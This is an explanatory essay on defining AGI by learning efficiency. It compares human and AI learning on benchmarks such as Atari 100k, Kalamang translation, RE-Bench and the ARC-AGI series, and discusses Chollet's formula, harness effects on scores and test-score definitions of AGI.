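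Atari 100k gives the person and the program the same amount of practice, but the person starts with far more prior experience. An adult has been seeing for decades, already knows that ladders are for climbing, and can guess that a skull means danger. The program has to work out from the pixels that there are objects. But it can store its two hours of play and train on them repeatedly, as BabyLM models do with text.

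A language model brings a lot of knowledge to a new game, so comparing it with people is fairer in this respect. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose measuring general intelligence by how well a system learns all the games that people could invent and enjoy, compared with people who have the same experience, time or other resources. Their first version contains 100 games, which a language model adapted from popular titles in Apple's App Store and on Steam, and people corrected. They keep 90% of the games private to limit contamination.

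In the experiment, 106 people each played ten of the 100 games for two minutes per game. Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played every game three times. Since the models were too slow to play live, the harness paused the game every second, showed the model recent screenshots and its own notes, and prompted it for its next moves. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score. All seven made almost no progress on 30 to 40% of the games, and they were weakest on games that required memory, planning or working out hidden rules.

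Ying and colleagues average the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. Very low scores pull this mean down sharply, which makes the gap look larger. A model that got 25% of the human score on 65 games and the minimum of 1% on the other 35 would have a geometric mean of 8% and an ordinary average of about 17%, both of which are poor. GPT-6 Astra has since done well on the ARC Prize Foundation's unfamiliar games, so a current model would probably do better on Ying and colleagues' games too.

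The experiment also gave models and people the same two minutes of game time, but models took 12 to 18 times as long by the clock because the game paused while they computed. Slow reactions don't seem to explain the models' low scores, since they did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games. Still, if a definition limited total time, models would have had about ten seconds of play where people had two minutes.

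### From one textbook

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used it in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, which introduced the Machine Translation from One Book benchmark. They gave language models a linguist's grammar, a bilingual word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and asked them to translate new sentences. One person learned the language from the same materials and took the same test.

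Tanzer and colleagues scored the translations with chrF, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference version. The best models scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while the person scored 51.6 and 57.0. None of the models could take in the whole grammar at once, so they worked from extracts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in all of it, and in 2024 Google reported that the model translated into Kalamang about as well as the person.

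This is the cleanest of the four comparisons, because the task was new to both learners and the teaching materials were identical. Its main weakness is that the human baseline is one person, who may have been unusually good or bad at languages. The task may also not be new to more recent models, because the grammar is free to download and may be in their pretraining data.

Two learners given the same materials may use them differently. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the book's example sentences from its explanations of grammar and found that almost all the improvement in the models' translations came from the examples. A person can learn a rule such as "the verb comes last" from one line of explanation, but these models apparently gained little from such lines. The difference would matter in a job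 whose handbook states many rules and gives few worked cases, as the insurance clerk's could well do.

### From the start of a job

RE-Bench gave people and AI agents equal hours on the same seven tasks in machine-learning research, such as making a training program run faster without changing its results. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues designed the tasks at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, which published RE-Bench in 2024. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, and agents built on models from that year worked in the same environments.

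With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high with 32 hours, which the testers divided among several attempts. The curves cross, as in the invented insurance example. The agents used models that are now old, so the crossing point has probably moved well beyond eight hours.

But these hours are mostly working time, which a person or system spends producing a particular result. Learning time is spent beforehand, getting better at that kind of work. A surgeon may train for ten years and then take two hours over an operation. RE-Bench limited working time but not prior learning, which included the experts' careers and the models' pretraining. METR's later measure, the time horizon, also grades tasks by how long they take people who already have the skills.

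An agent that learns nothing can still score higher when given more working time, which can look like learning. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts and forgets each one completely. If it makes four attempts and the judge counts the best, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, even though each attempt is still only 20% likely to succeed.

To isolate learning, a tester could hold working time constant and vary experience. An agent and a new employee might each get 20 similar assignments from one company, one per day, with feedback each evening. The tester would shuffle the order so that later assignments are not easier. If the employee's average rises from 50% on the first five to 80% on the last five and the agent's stays at 65%, only the employee has learned the job, though the agent did better at first. An agent with frozen weights could still improve if its harness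 kept good notes. Over several weeks, however, the notes might become too long to fit in the model's input, and the agent would have to choose what to keep.

### Pretraining as evolution and upbringing

The argument for leaving pretraining out of the budget is that it gives a model priors before the task begins, as evolution and childhood do for a person. Turing's plan to educate a child machine allows the same comparison. Atari 100k gives some idea of how a machine learns without priors. After two hours of play, it may still be at 15% of the human level on a simple game. The human players, however, already had years of experience, and a test on the same terms would have to use newborns.

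One objection is that people inherit very little data from evolution. The essay *AI Learning Efficiency* points out that the human genome contains about 700 megabytes of information, which has to cover the whole body as well as the brain. The weights of a fairly small version of Llama 3.1 take up about 12 gigabytes. Training text is much larger still. At about four bytes per token, Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens come to about 8 terabytes, more than 11,000 times the size of the genome. Genes also don't vary with the language a person's parents speak, so whatever they contribute to language must work for any language. The essay concludes that people inherit a capacity for learning more than a store of knowledge.

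That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't settle how to count evolution's contribution. The size of the genome measures what evolution passed on, but not the resources used to find it. Natural selection produced those 700 megabytes over hundreds of millions of years. If a developer put a similar effort into searching for a short learning program, we would count the resources used in the search as well as the size of the program.

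Defenders of the comparison can also point out that words are a small part of what a child takes in. Twelve waking hours a day for four years is 17,520 hours of sight, sound and touch. If the senses delivered only 127 kilobytes a second, about as much as a low-quality video, the total would equal Llama 2's 8 terabytes. This is a good reply to anyone who counts only words, but it is weaker than it seems because most of that stream is repetitive, and children born blind learn to talk without the visual part.

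The more serious objection is that pretraining may contain the task itself. Evolution could not have prepared anyone for payroll software, but a model may have read hundreds of accounting textbooks, the program's manual, and users' complaints about it. The model would then spend its week of training reviewing material that the accountant was learning for the first time. Upbringing can cause the same problem on a smaller scale, since a shopkeeper's child may know bookkeeping before the first lesson. But judges can ask a person about prior experience, while developers rarely publish a full list of their pretraining data.

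Testers can answer much of this objection by using private or newly invented tasks. Some tasks will still resemble the model's training data, because one payroll system resembles another, but an experienced accountant has the same advantage. A workable rule would be to leave pretraining out of the budget and reject any task that is clearly closer to the model's training than to the human comparator's experience.

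If pretraining counts as a resource, every leading model fails regardless of its test results, because it has used thousands of times as much language as a person. Only models like those in BabyLM could qualify, and they don't yet learn reliably from instructions. If pretraining counts as priors, the verdict depends on experiments like the ones above, and the results so far are mixed. Models roughly matched people on Kalamang but did much worse on the 100 casual games.

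*AI Learning Efficiency* takes the stricter view and argues that a system which is bad at learning should probably not be called generally intelligent. This argument treats the training process and the finished model as a single learner. BabyLM's results, and the trillions of tokens in commercial pretraining, show that the training process is very inefficient, but not that the finished model needs a lot of data to learn its next task. Gemini 1.5 Pro's translations suggest that it sometimes doesn't. An employer who wants a payroll clerk would care how efficiently the finished model learns, while a scientist who wants to know how children acquire language would care about the efficiency of the training process.

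### Compute, energy, money and calendar time

Even if judges agree to count from birth, the result depends on the unit of measurement. The table compares a person up to age 20 with the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion weights.

| Unit | Person to age 20 | Llama 2 in pretraining | Model relative to person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | about 100 million words | 2 trillion tokens | 20,000 times as much |
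| Energy | 3.5 megawatt-hours | 690 megawatt-hours | 200 times as much |
| Computation | 6 × 10²³ operations | 8 × 10²³ operations | about the same |
| Calendar time | 20 years | about 6 months | one fortieth |

The energy figures assume that a brain uses 20 watts and that Meta's chips ran at their rated 400 watts for the 1.72 million chip-hours it reported. They leave out the rest of the body, the cooling of the data centre, and the experiments before the final training run. A common rule of thumb, six operations per weight per token, puts the computation for training Llama 2 at 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The figure for the brain is much less certain. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith suggests that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match a brain, but considers values from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. Llama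 2 may therefore have used anywhere from about a hundredth of the person's computation to over a hundred times as much.

So a model that fails badly on data could pass on computation and would easily pass on calendar time. The BabyLM organisers set no limit on computing power in their 2026 rules, partly because some estimates suggest that entrants are unlikely to use more computation than a child's brain does. This reasoning is weaker for larger models. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the biggest version of Llama 3.1, about 60 times the table's figure for a person.

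Once a system has been trained, running it usually costs less than paying a person. In RE-Bench, an eight-hour run by an agent cost about $120, whereas METR paid its experts about $1,850 on average for the same time, or roughly the cost of 15 runs. Whether the system is still cheaper when pretraining is included depends on how many jobs it does. A model that cost $100 million to train would be far too expensive for a single job, but over a million jobs the training cost comes to $100 each.

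The right unit depends on the practical question. Calendar time matters to a company that needs someone to do the job by next month, and money matters to its finance director. A definition based on learning matters most when examples are scarce. Data is the right unit in that case, so the definition should limit data first. Limits on money or time would then be extra conditions, and a judge who adds them should explain their purpose.

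### When many copies learn at once

A company can run many copies of a model at once and train one model on all their work, so a model can get far more experience than a human trainee in the same calendar time. Suppose that 1,000 copies each process insurance claims for a 40-hour week, and that the developer then trains one model on all their records. That model has learned from 40,000 hours of work, or about 20 years of full-time employment, while a human trainee would have had 40 hours of experience in the same week.

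A judge should count all 40,000 hours when asking whether the system learns as a person does, because the final model has learned from all of them, but should count one week when asking how soon machines could take over claims processing. If the copies never share what they learn, each has only its own 40 hours of experience. Running a thousand of them gets more work done, or gives more chances at one good result, without making any of them more skilled.

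Copying also affects the comparison with childhood, because a model can be pretrained once and then copied, while every new employee needs their own upbringing. Together, 20,000 teenagers who had each heard 100 million words would have heard 2 trillion, about as many as Llama 2 was trained on. If one model eventually did the work of 20,000 people, it would have used no more words per worker than they did. This makes pretraining look much less wasteful as an investment, but the model is still no more efficient as a learner, since no single person needs anything like 2 trillion words.

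Adding copies of an AI system can't speed up some kinds of experience. A lender learns that a five-year loan was a mistake only when the borrower fails to pay, and a farmer gets one harvest a year from each field. Old records can help if they exist. For a new type of loan or a new crop, a thousand copies could watch more cases at once, but they would wait as long as a person for the first results.

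## Skill-acquisition efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) proposed that judges count only the part of a learner's past that helps with the task at hand, rather than all or none of it. Chollet, then at Google, built this rule into a formula for intelligence and published a set of puzzles with it. The puzzles grew into the ARC-AGI series, probably the best-known attempt to turn a definition based on learning into a test.

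### Skill and intelligence

Chollet defines skill as how well a system does a particular task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills. He argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like, either by writing their own knowledge into the program or by training it on unlimited data. A high score at chess is therefore weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person, who must have learned the game with abilities that also work on other things.

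In Chollet's formal setup, an intelligent system studies examples of a task and writes a "skill program" for it. After training, the program has to handle new situations on its own. Chollet attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system that wrote it. A language model fits both descriptions. Like a skill program, it is the product of training, but it also learns new tasks from examples in its input.

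### The formula, term by term

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks, with respect to priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. In slightly simplified notation:

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that a judge places on solving it. C stands for a curriculum, meaning one particular sequence of training examples and feedback, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system that succeeds half the time loses roughly half its score.

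The other three terms measure information using algorithmic complexity, H, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A million zeros have a low H because a short program can print them, whereas a million random digits have a high H. H(X | Y) is the length of the shortest program that produces X from Y. S is the shortest program that does the task at level θ.

P, for priors, is the share of S that the system already contains when training begins:

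P = [H(S) − H(S | system at the start)] / H(S)

P includes only knowledge relevant to the task. For a language model learning payroll, it includes what the model learned from accounting textbooks but almost nothing from the French poetry in its pretraining data.

E, for experience, is the relevant information that the system gains in training, added up over all the steps:

E = Σ [H(S | system) − H(S | system, new data)] / H(S)

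Noise and repetition of what the system has already learned add nothing to E. If a fast learner needs only ten examples and a slow learner needs a hundred, E includes ten examples for the fast learner and a hundred for the slow one.

GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of S that is still missing even with the system's initial knowledge and the simplest program that fits the training examples perfectly:

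GD = H(S | simplest training solution, system at the start) / H(S)

Chollet describes GD in prose as the share that these two things explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained, and only the formula fits the rest of his argument. He illustrates the idea with points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true", so the simplest rule is "true if above zero". That rule fails on the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. If the simplest rule had also worked on the test, GD would have been zero and the task would have added nothing to the system's score.

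### Equal skill, unequal intelligence

Suppose two programs, A and B, learn a new card game, and both end up winning 60% of their games against the same opponents. The shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long. A's makers gave it very little to start with, while B's makers programmed in the strategy of several similar games. The numbers are invented.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant knowledge at the start | 100 bits, P = 0.1 | 600 bits, P = 0.6 |
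| Relevant information from training | 400 bits, E = 0.4 | 200 bits, E = 0.2 |
| Still missing | 500 bits, GD = 0.5 | 200 bits, GD = 0.2 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 |

If both programs always succeed and the judge values the skill equally in each, A is four times as intelligent as B on this task. A can play well without the missing 500 bits because it only has to find a program that wins often enough, not reproduce the shortest one. B needed only half as much information from training as A, so a test that ignored priors would have ranked B higher.

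A system that already knew the whole game would have a P near 1 and a GD near 0, so it would score close to zero. That makes sense for a measure of intelligence, but it means the formula can't define AGI by itself, because a machine trained in advance on every human job would score close to zero. The formula also has no pass mark, so someone would still have to decide how much intelligence is enough for AGI.

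### Quantities that nobody can compute

No program can calculate H in general. To find the shortest program that produces something, it would have to run every shorter one, and no general method exists for identifying which of them would never stop. Compressing a file gives an upper limit for its H, but nobody knows the shortest program for playing bridge or doing a payroll, or how much of that program a model's billions of weights already contain. The judge also has to choose the tasks and their values, and Chollet calls these choices subjective.

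Chollet accepts that fully quantifying priors would be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, fixing a level of skill that all of them can reach, and measuring the experience each one needs to reach it. He presents his definition of intelligence as useful for research, not as the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue on his theory, doubts that skill-acquisition efficiency captures the whole intuitive idea of intelligence, but agrees that such efficiency is a manifestation of it.

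### From the formula to a grid puzzle

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to avoid most of these measurements. The puzzles rely on Core Knowledge, which some developmental psychologists believe people are born with. It includes basic geometry, a sense of small numbers, and the ideas that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. Ideally, every test-taker has these priors and further knowledge doesn't help. Each puzzle comes with only 3.3 examples on average, which limits experience. Each also has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them.

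In one puzzle, each example consists of two coloured grids. The input grid contains a red object and a blue object with a gap between them. In the output grid, the red object has moved towards the blue one until they touch. The test-taker isn't told the rule, and has to draw the output for a new input grid from scratch, with every cell correct. If the red object moved three cells to the right in one example, a test-taker might guess that it always does, but would have to drop that idea after seeing it move down in another.

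The 2019 set is now called ARC-AGI-1. Chollet thought then that no existing machine-learning method could make real progress on it. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through large numbers of small programs. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5%. At the end of that year, rapid progress came from OpenAI's o1 and o3, early reasoning models that work through many intermediate steps before answering. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% by July 2026.

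ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same kind of grids but rules that take more steps to work out. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for version 1. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%, and ARC Prize reports that the best commercial model that December, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. Seven months later, Opus 5 scored 90.4%.

Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation in 2024, and it now runs the tests. Its paper on the next version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), attributes these gains partly to better reasoning and partly to training on similar puzzles. As an example, it describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received the grids as digits, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor the colour each digit represents. Gemini still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses, so its training data probably included a lot about ARC.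 The example doesn't show how much this exposure raised its score.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games that test whether a system can explore an unfamiliar place, work out its rules and its goal, and plan accordingly. The foundation says an AGI must be able to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", which defines AGI by its ability to learn.

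A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button, and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The first level introduces the basic mechanics and later levels combine them with others. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real things, and conventions such as green for "go".

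To check that two games were different enough, the designers considered whether a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This test is a rough, practical version of the comparison between programs in Chollet's formula.

The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models over the internet and another 55 fully private games for its competition. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics.

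Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and a game could qualify only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore refers to people collectively. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester would score only 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but under the scoring rule a player who completed only some levels could easily score that low.

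### The scoring rule

The score depends on the number of actions, meaning moves that affect the game. A model's internal reasoning and its use of tools don't count. If the model completes a level in a actions and the human baseline is h, then

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. If there are two in the middle, the foundation uses the slower one. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The foundation stops a model that has used five times the baseline, so a completed level is worth at least 4%. The published rule is slightly inconsistent, because the text caps a level's score at 115% but the formula squares 1.15 and so allows 132%.

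Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 5 a weight of 5. In this invented example, the model completes the first four levels.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | did not finish | 0% |

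The weighted average is 5.5/15, or 37%. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 here, so very fast play on the easy levels can't make up for failing the last one. The total score is the average over all games, not the share of games solved, so a model that completed every level in twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%.

Version 3 puts some parts of Chollet's formula into practice better than others.

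| Term | Treatment in ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Skill, θ | completing a level |
| Value, ω | more for later levels, the same for every game |
| Priors, P | no measurement, but the games should need only Core Knowledge |
| Experience, E | the number of actions |
| Generalisation difficulty, GD | no measurement, but the private games differ from the public ones |

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

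These scores are from the semi-private games, run with the foundation's own software, which runs every company's model the same way. The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
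| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The test conditions changed slightly over this period. A thread by the foundation, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, links to a revised prompt that explicitly invites models to carry useful context from one turn to the next. This may have helped later models a little, but it is unlikely to explain much of the rise in scores from under 1% to 62.7%.

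### Two harnesses and two scores for Astra

In July OpenAI complained about the foundation's harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and kept only a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games then rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that its official scores use a standard setup without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair.

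In September, the ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra with both its standard harness and a provider adapter. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep in the standard harness. The provider adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and shorten long histories. Each run covered the semi-private games at one of several reasoning levels.

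| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The 99.9% is the best of six adapter runs, but the worst scored 96.7%, so choosing the best barely matters. Memory made far more difference than the reasoning setting did. With the adapter and no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best on the standard harness.

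Astra's 62.7% is the right figure to compare with other companies' models and with its predecessor's 7.8%. Many news reports instead compared 99.9% with 7.8%, which mixes the two setups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that TNW's own coverage did the same. The closest available comparison for the adapter is OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although that score came from the easier public games.

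The adapter score is probably more informative for comparing Astra with people. Human players can remember what they were thinking a few moves ago, so a harness that erases a model's reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage. The adapter also consists of general features that any customer can use, not hints about the games. The foundation still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. That would be impressive, but it requires a system to decide in advance everything it will need to remember, which the human testers didn't have to do.

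With the adapter and at the max setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline excludes everyone who failed the level, so it is a stricter standard than the average tester. The foundation had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games the systems solved, and it acknowledges that Astra did not. However, the foundation said in its April paper that beating the test would require human-level efficiency across all the private games, and these scores cover only the semi-private half.

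### Do the games predict anything else?

One objection to ARC-AGI-3 is that it tests only one class of puzzle. The foundation concedes that its games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and that they don't represent the open-ended real world. It therefore matters whether a system that learns these games quickly also learns other things quickly.

People's IQ scores predict how well they do on many other cognitive tasks, and in 2019 Chollet thought a machine that solved ARC at a human level could likewise learn a wide range of work from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and listed the lack of evidence for it among ARC's weaknesses. His argument about chess is a further reason for doubt. A puzzle score may predict a person's other abilities because people acquire their abilities in similar ways, but the same prediction could fail for a machine.

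The evidence since then is mixed. The foundation claims that version 1 was the only benchmark to pinpoint the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and those models have since become very useful for programming. This is encouraging, but one case can't establish a correlation. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 at launch on the Intelligence Index, a broad set of tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. This was no better than its predecessor, even though Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was eight times as high. Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, and its tests may miss improvements in learning. A better check would be to teach a dozen models several unfamiliar jobs and see whether those with higher ARC-AGI-3 scores learn faster.

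### Training on similar games

Developers could also invent thousands of similar games and train their models on them. The foundation believes that AI companies did this with the earlier puzzles, perhaps by accident. It therefore keeps 110 of version 3's 135 games private, makes them unlike the public ones, and never reports scores on the public set. To show how little those scores mean, it released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves.

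The foundation also keeps game-specific harnesses off its official leaderboard, with good reason. A harness from Duke University researchers raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0.0% on another. The extra skill came from the harness's designers and helped only on some games.

These precautions work well against memorised games and handmade strategies, but they can't stop a company from training on many varied games of its own. Astra's score doesn't show whether OpenAI did so. A model with that training might be very good at learning new grid games, which would be a real ability but a much narrower one than being able to learn any human skill. The semi-private games could also leak, because a commercial model receives them through its maker's servers. Running Astra on the fully private games would help to rule out leaks. To find out whether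 Astra had trained on similar games, the foundation would need a test with a very different format.

### What an action count leaves out

The score does not count the computing a model does before each move, which can be enormous. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, and it estimates that the energy their brains used would have cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

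The foundation publishes each system's cost alongside its score. It argues that cost measures computing, while the number of actions measures how much experience a system needed. This is a good reply if the purpose is to test learning.

Pretraining is a harder problem because priors appear in Chollet's formula but not in the scoring rule. The foundation limits the games to Core Knowledge in the hope of making other knowledge useless, but it probably can't do so completely. Astra's training data may well have included many descriptions of puzzle games, and many of the testers must have played some. Astra learned these games in fewer moves than people did, but nobody has measured either side's priors, so the results don't show that it is more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

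### A harder test after each success

Each time AI systems have done well on a version of ARC, the designers have moved on to a harder one. The foundation says the series measures the remaining gap between AI and people, so the tests have to change as the gap does, though a company might reasonably complain that it can never pass. When the foundation launched version 3, it warned that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it said of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

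This reply is consistent, because the foundation's definition requires any skill a person can acquire and each version of the test covers only a few. A high score therefore removes only one objection to a claim of AGI, although a low score can count strongly against it. But the reply leaves companies without a pass mark. In 2024 Chollet suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That would be a reasonable place to stop, but it depends on how hard the designers look for such tasks, and their search has no deadline.

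The foundation is considering how its next tests might measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Most people could do neither on request. A test of these abilities might be valuable, but it would no longer measure whether a system can learn what a person can, and it would break the foundation's rule that its tests should be easy for humans.

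## Definitions by test scores

A benchmark definition of AGI specifies its tests and pass mark in advance. The ARC Prize Foundation has so far declined to do this. If AGI were defined as any system that scores at least 90% on 20 named exams, an outsider could run the exams in a few days, and companies would know exactly what they had to achieve. But it is hard to choose the exams and pass mark so that only a generally intelligent system could pass.

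### Levels without a test

Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels describes what a test for AGI would have to measure, but doesn't supply one. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate a system's performance by how well it does a task compared with people, and its generality by how wide a range of tasks it does that well. A general system's level is the performance it reaches on most cognitive tasks.

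| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4, Virtuoso (later "Exceptional") | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human |

"Skilled adults" are people who already have the skill being judged, so a judge would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1, and thought level 2 probably best matched many earlier definitions of AGI. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, a 2025 update of Morris and colleagues' paper still put the best systems at level 1.

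Level 2 is harder to reach than "50th percentile" suggests, and like the employment test, it is probably beyond any individual. A typical accountant ranks near the middle among accountants but probably can't translate Portuguese, write software or draft a contract. Level 2 better describes a whole staff of average professionals in different fields.

Morris and colleagues' scale requires the ability to learn new skills, which they call essential to generality because nobody can prepare a system for every possible use. But they leave it to others to choose the tasks and decide what share a system must pass. They expect that share to be very high but probably not 100%. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Until someone builds it, a company has no way to prove a claim of AGI, though a critic can refute one by finding things that people can typically do and the system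 can't.

### Eight tasks out of ten

In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about whether AI could do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Seven are to follow a new film, understand a new novel, write short biographies without making things up, learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, write legal briefs without inventing cases, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and convert mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The other three are to write Pulitzer-worthy books, write Oscar-worthy screenplays, and make Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries.

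Marcus and Brundage wrote the list to settle a bet about progress, not to define AGI formally, but its clear pass mark makes it work like a definition. A system that could do all seven of the more ordinary tasks would be one short of passing. It would also need to produce at least one kind of prize-worthy work, which almost no human has done, so nearly everyone would fail the test. A system that managed two of the prize-level tasks could pass without learning the video games, the only task on the list that explicitly requires learning something new quickly, so a system that is bad at learning could qualify as AGI.

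Marcus had published a shorter list in 2022, which included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Morris and colleagues thought failing some of those tasks might show that a system was not an AGI, but doubted that passing them all would show that it was. The same doubt applies to the longer list, because ten tasks are a small sample of what people can do and a developer can prepare for each of them.

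### Ten abilities at 10% each

A test of underlying abilities might cover more than a list of finished products. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues including Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, defines an AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account of how human mental abilities are organised.

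The theory is based on a statistical method called factor analysis. Psychologists give many people many different tests and look for scores that rise and fall together. If people who are good at picturing a rotated shape are usually good at picturing a folded one, psychologists infer that both tests draw on a shared ability, in this case visual processing. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities like this one, and each broad ability into narrow ones.

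Hendrycks and colleagues test ten broad abilities and give each of them 10% of the total. Only a score of 100% signifies AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a document of several pages | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | solve competition problems in algebra | 4% | 10% |
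| On-the-spot reasoning | complete a pattern of shapes | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | answer questions about a film just after watching it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | recall the plot of a story two days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
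| Speed | copy out as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The scoring rules vary by task. For science, a system gets 1% if it earns the top mark in one subject on the Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take after university-level courses at school, and 2% if it does so in two or more. For one type of pattern puzzle, it gets 1% for reaching the human median and 2% for reaching the 90th percentile. It takes the puzzles once in words and once in pictures, so it can get up to 4%. For avoiding invented facts, it gets 4% if it gives false answers to fewer than 5% of a set of factual questions without searching the web, and nothing otherwise. GPT-5 got nothing for this, so its 4% for memory retrieval came entirely from producing ideas and words quickly.

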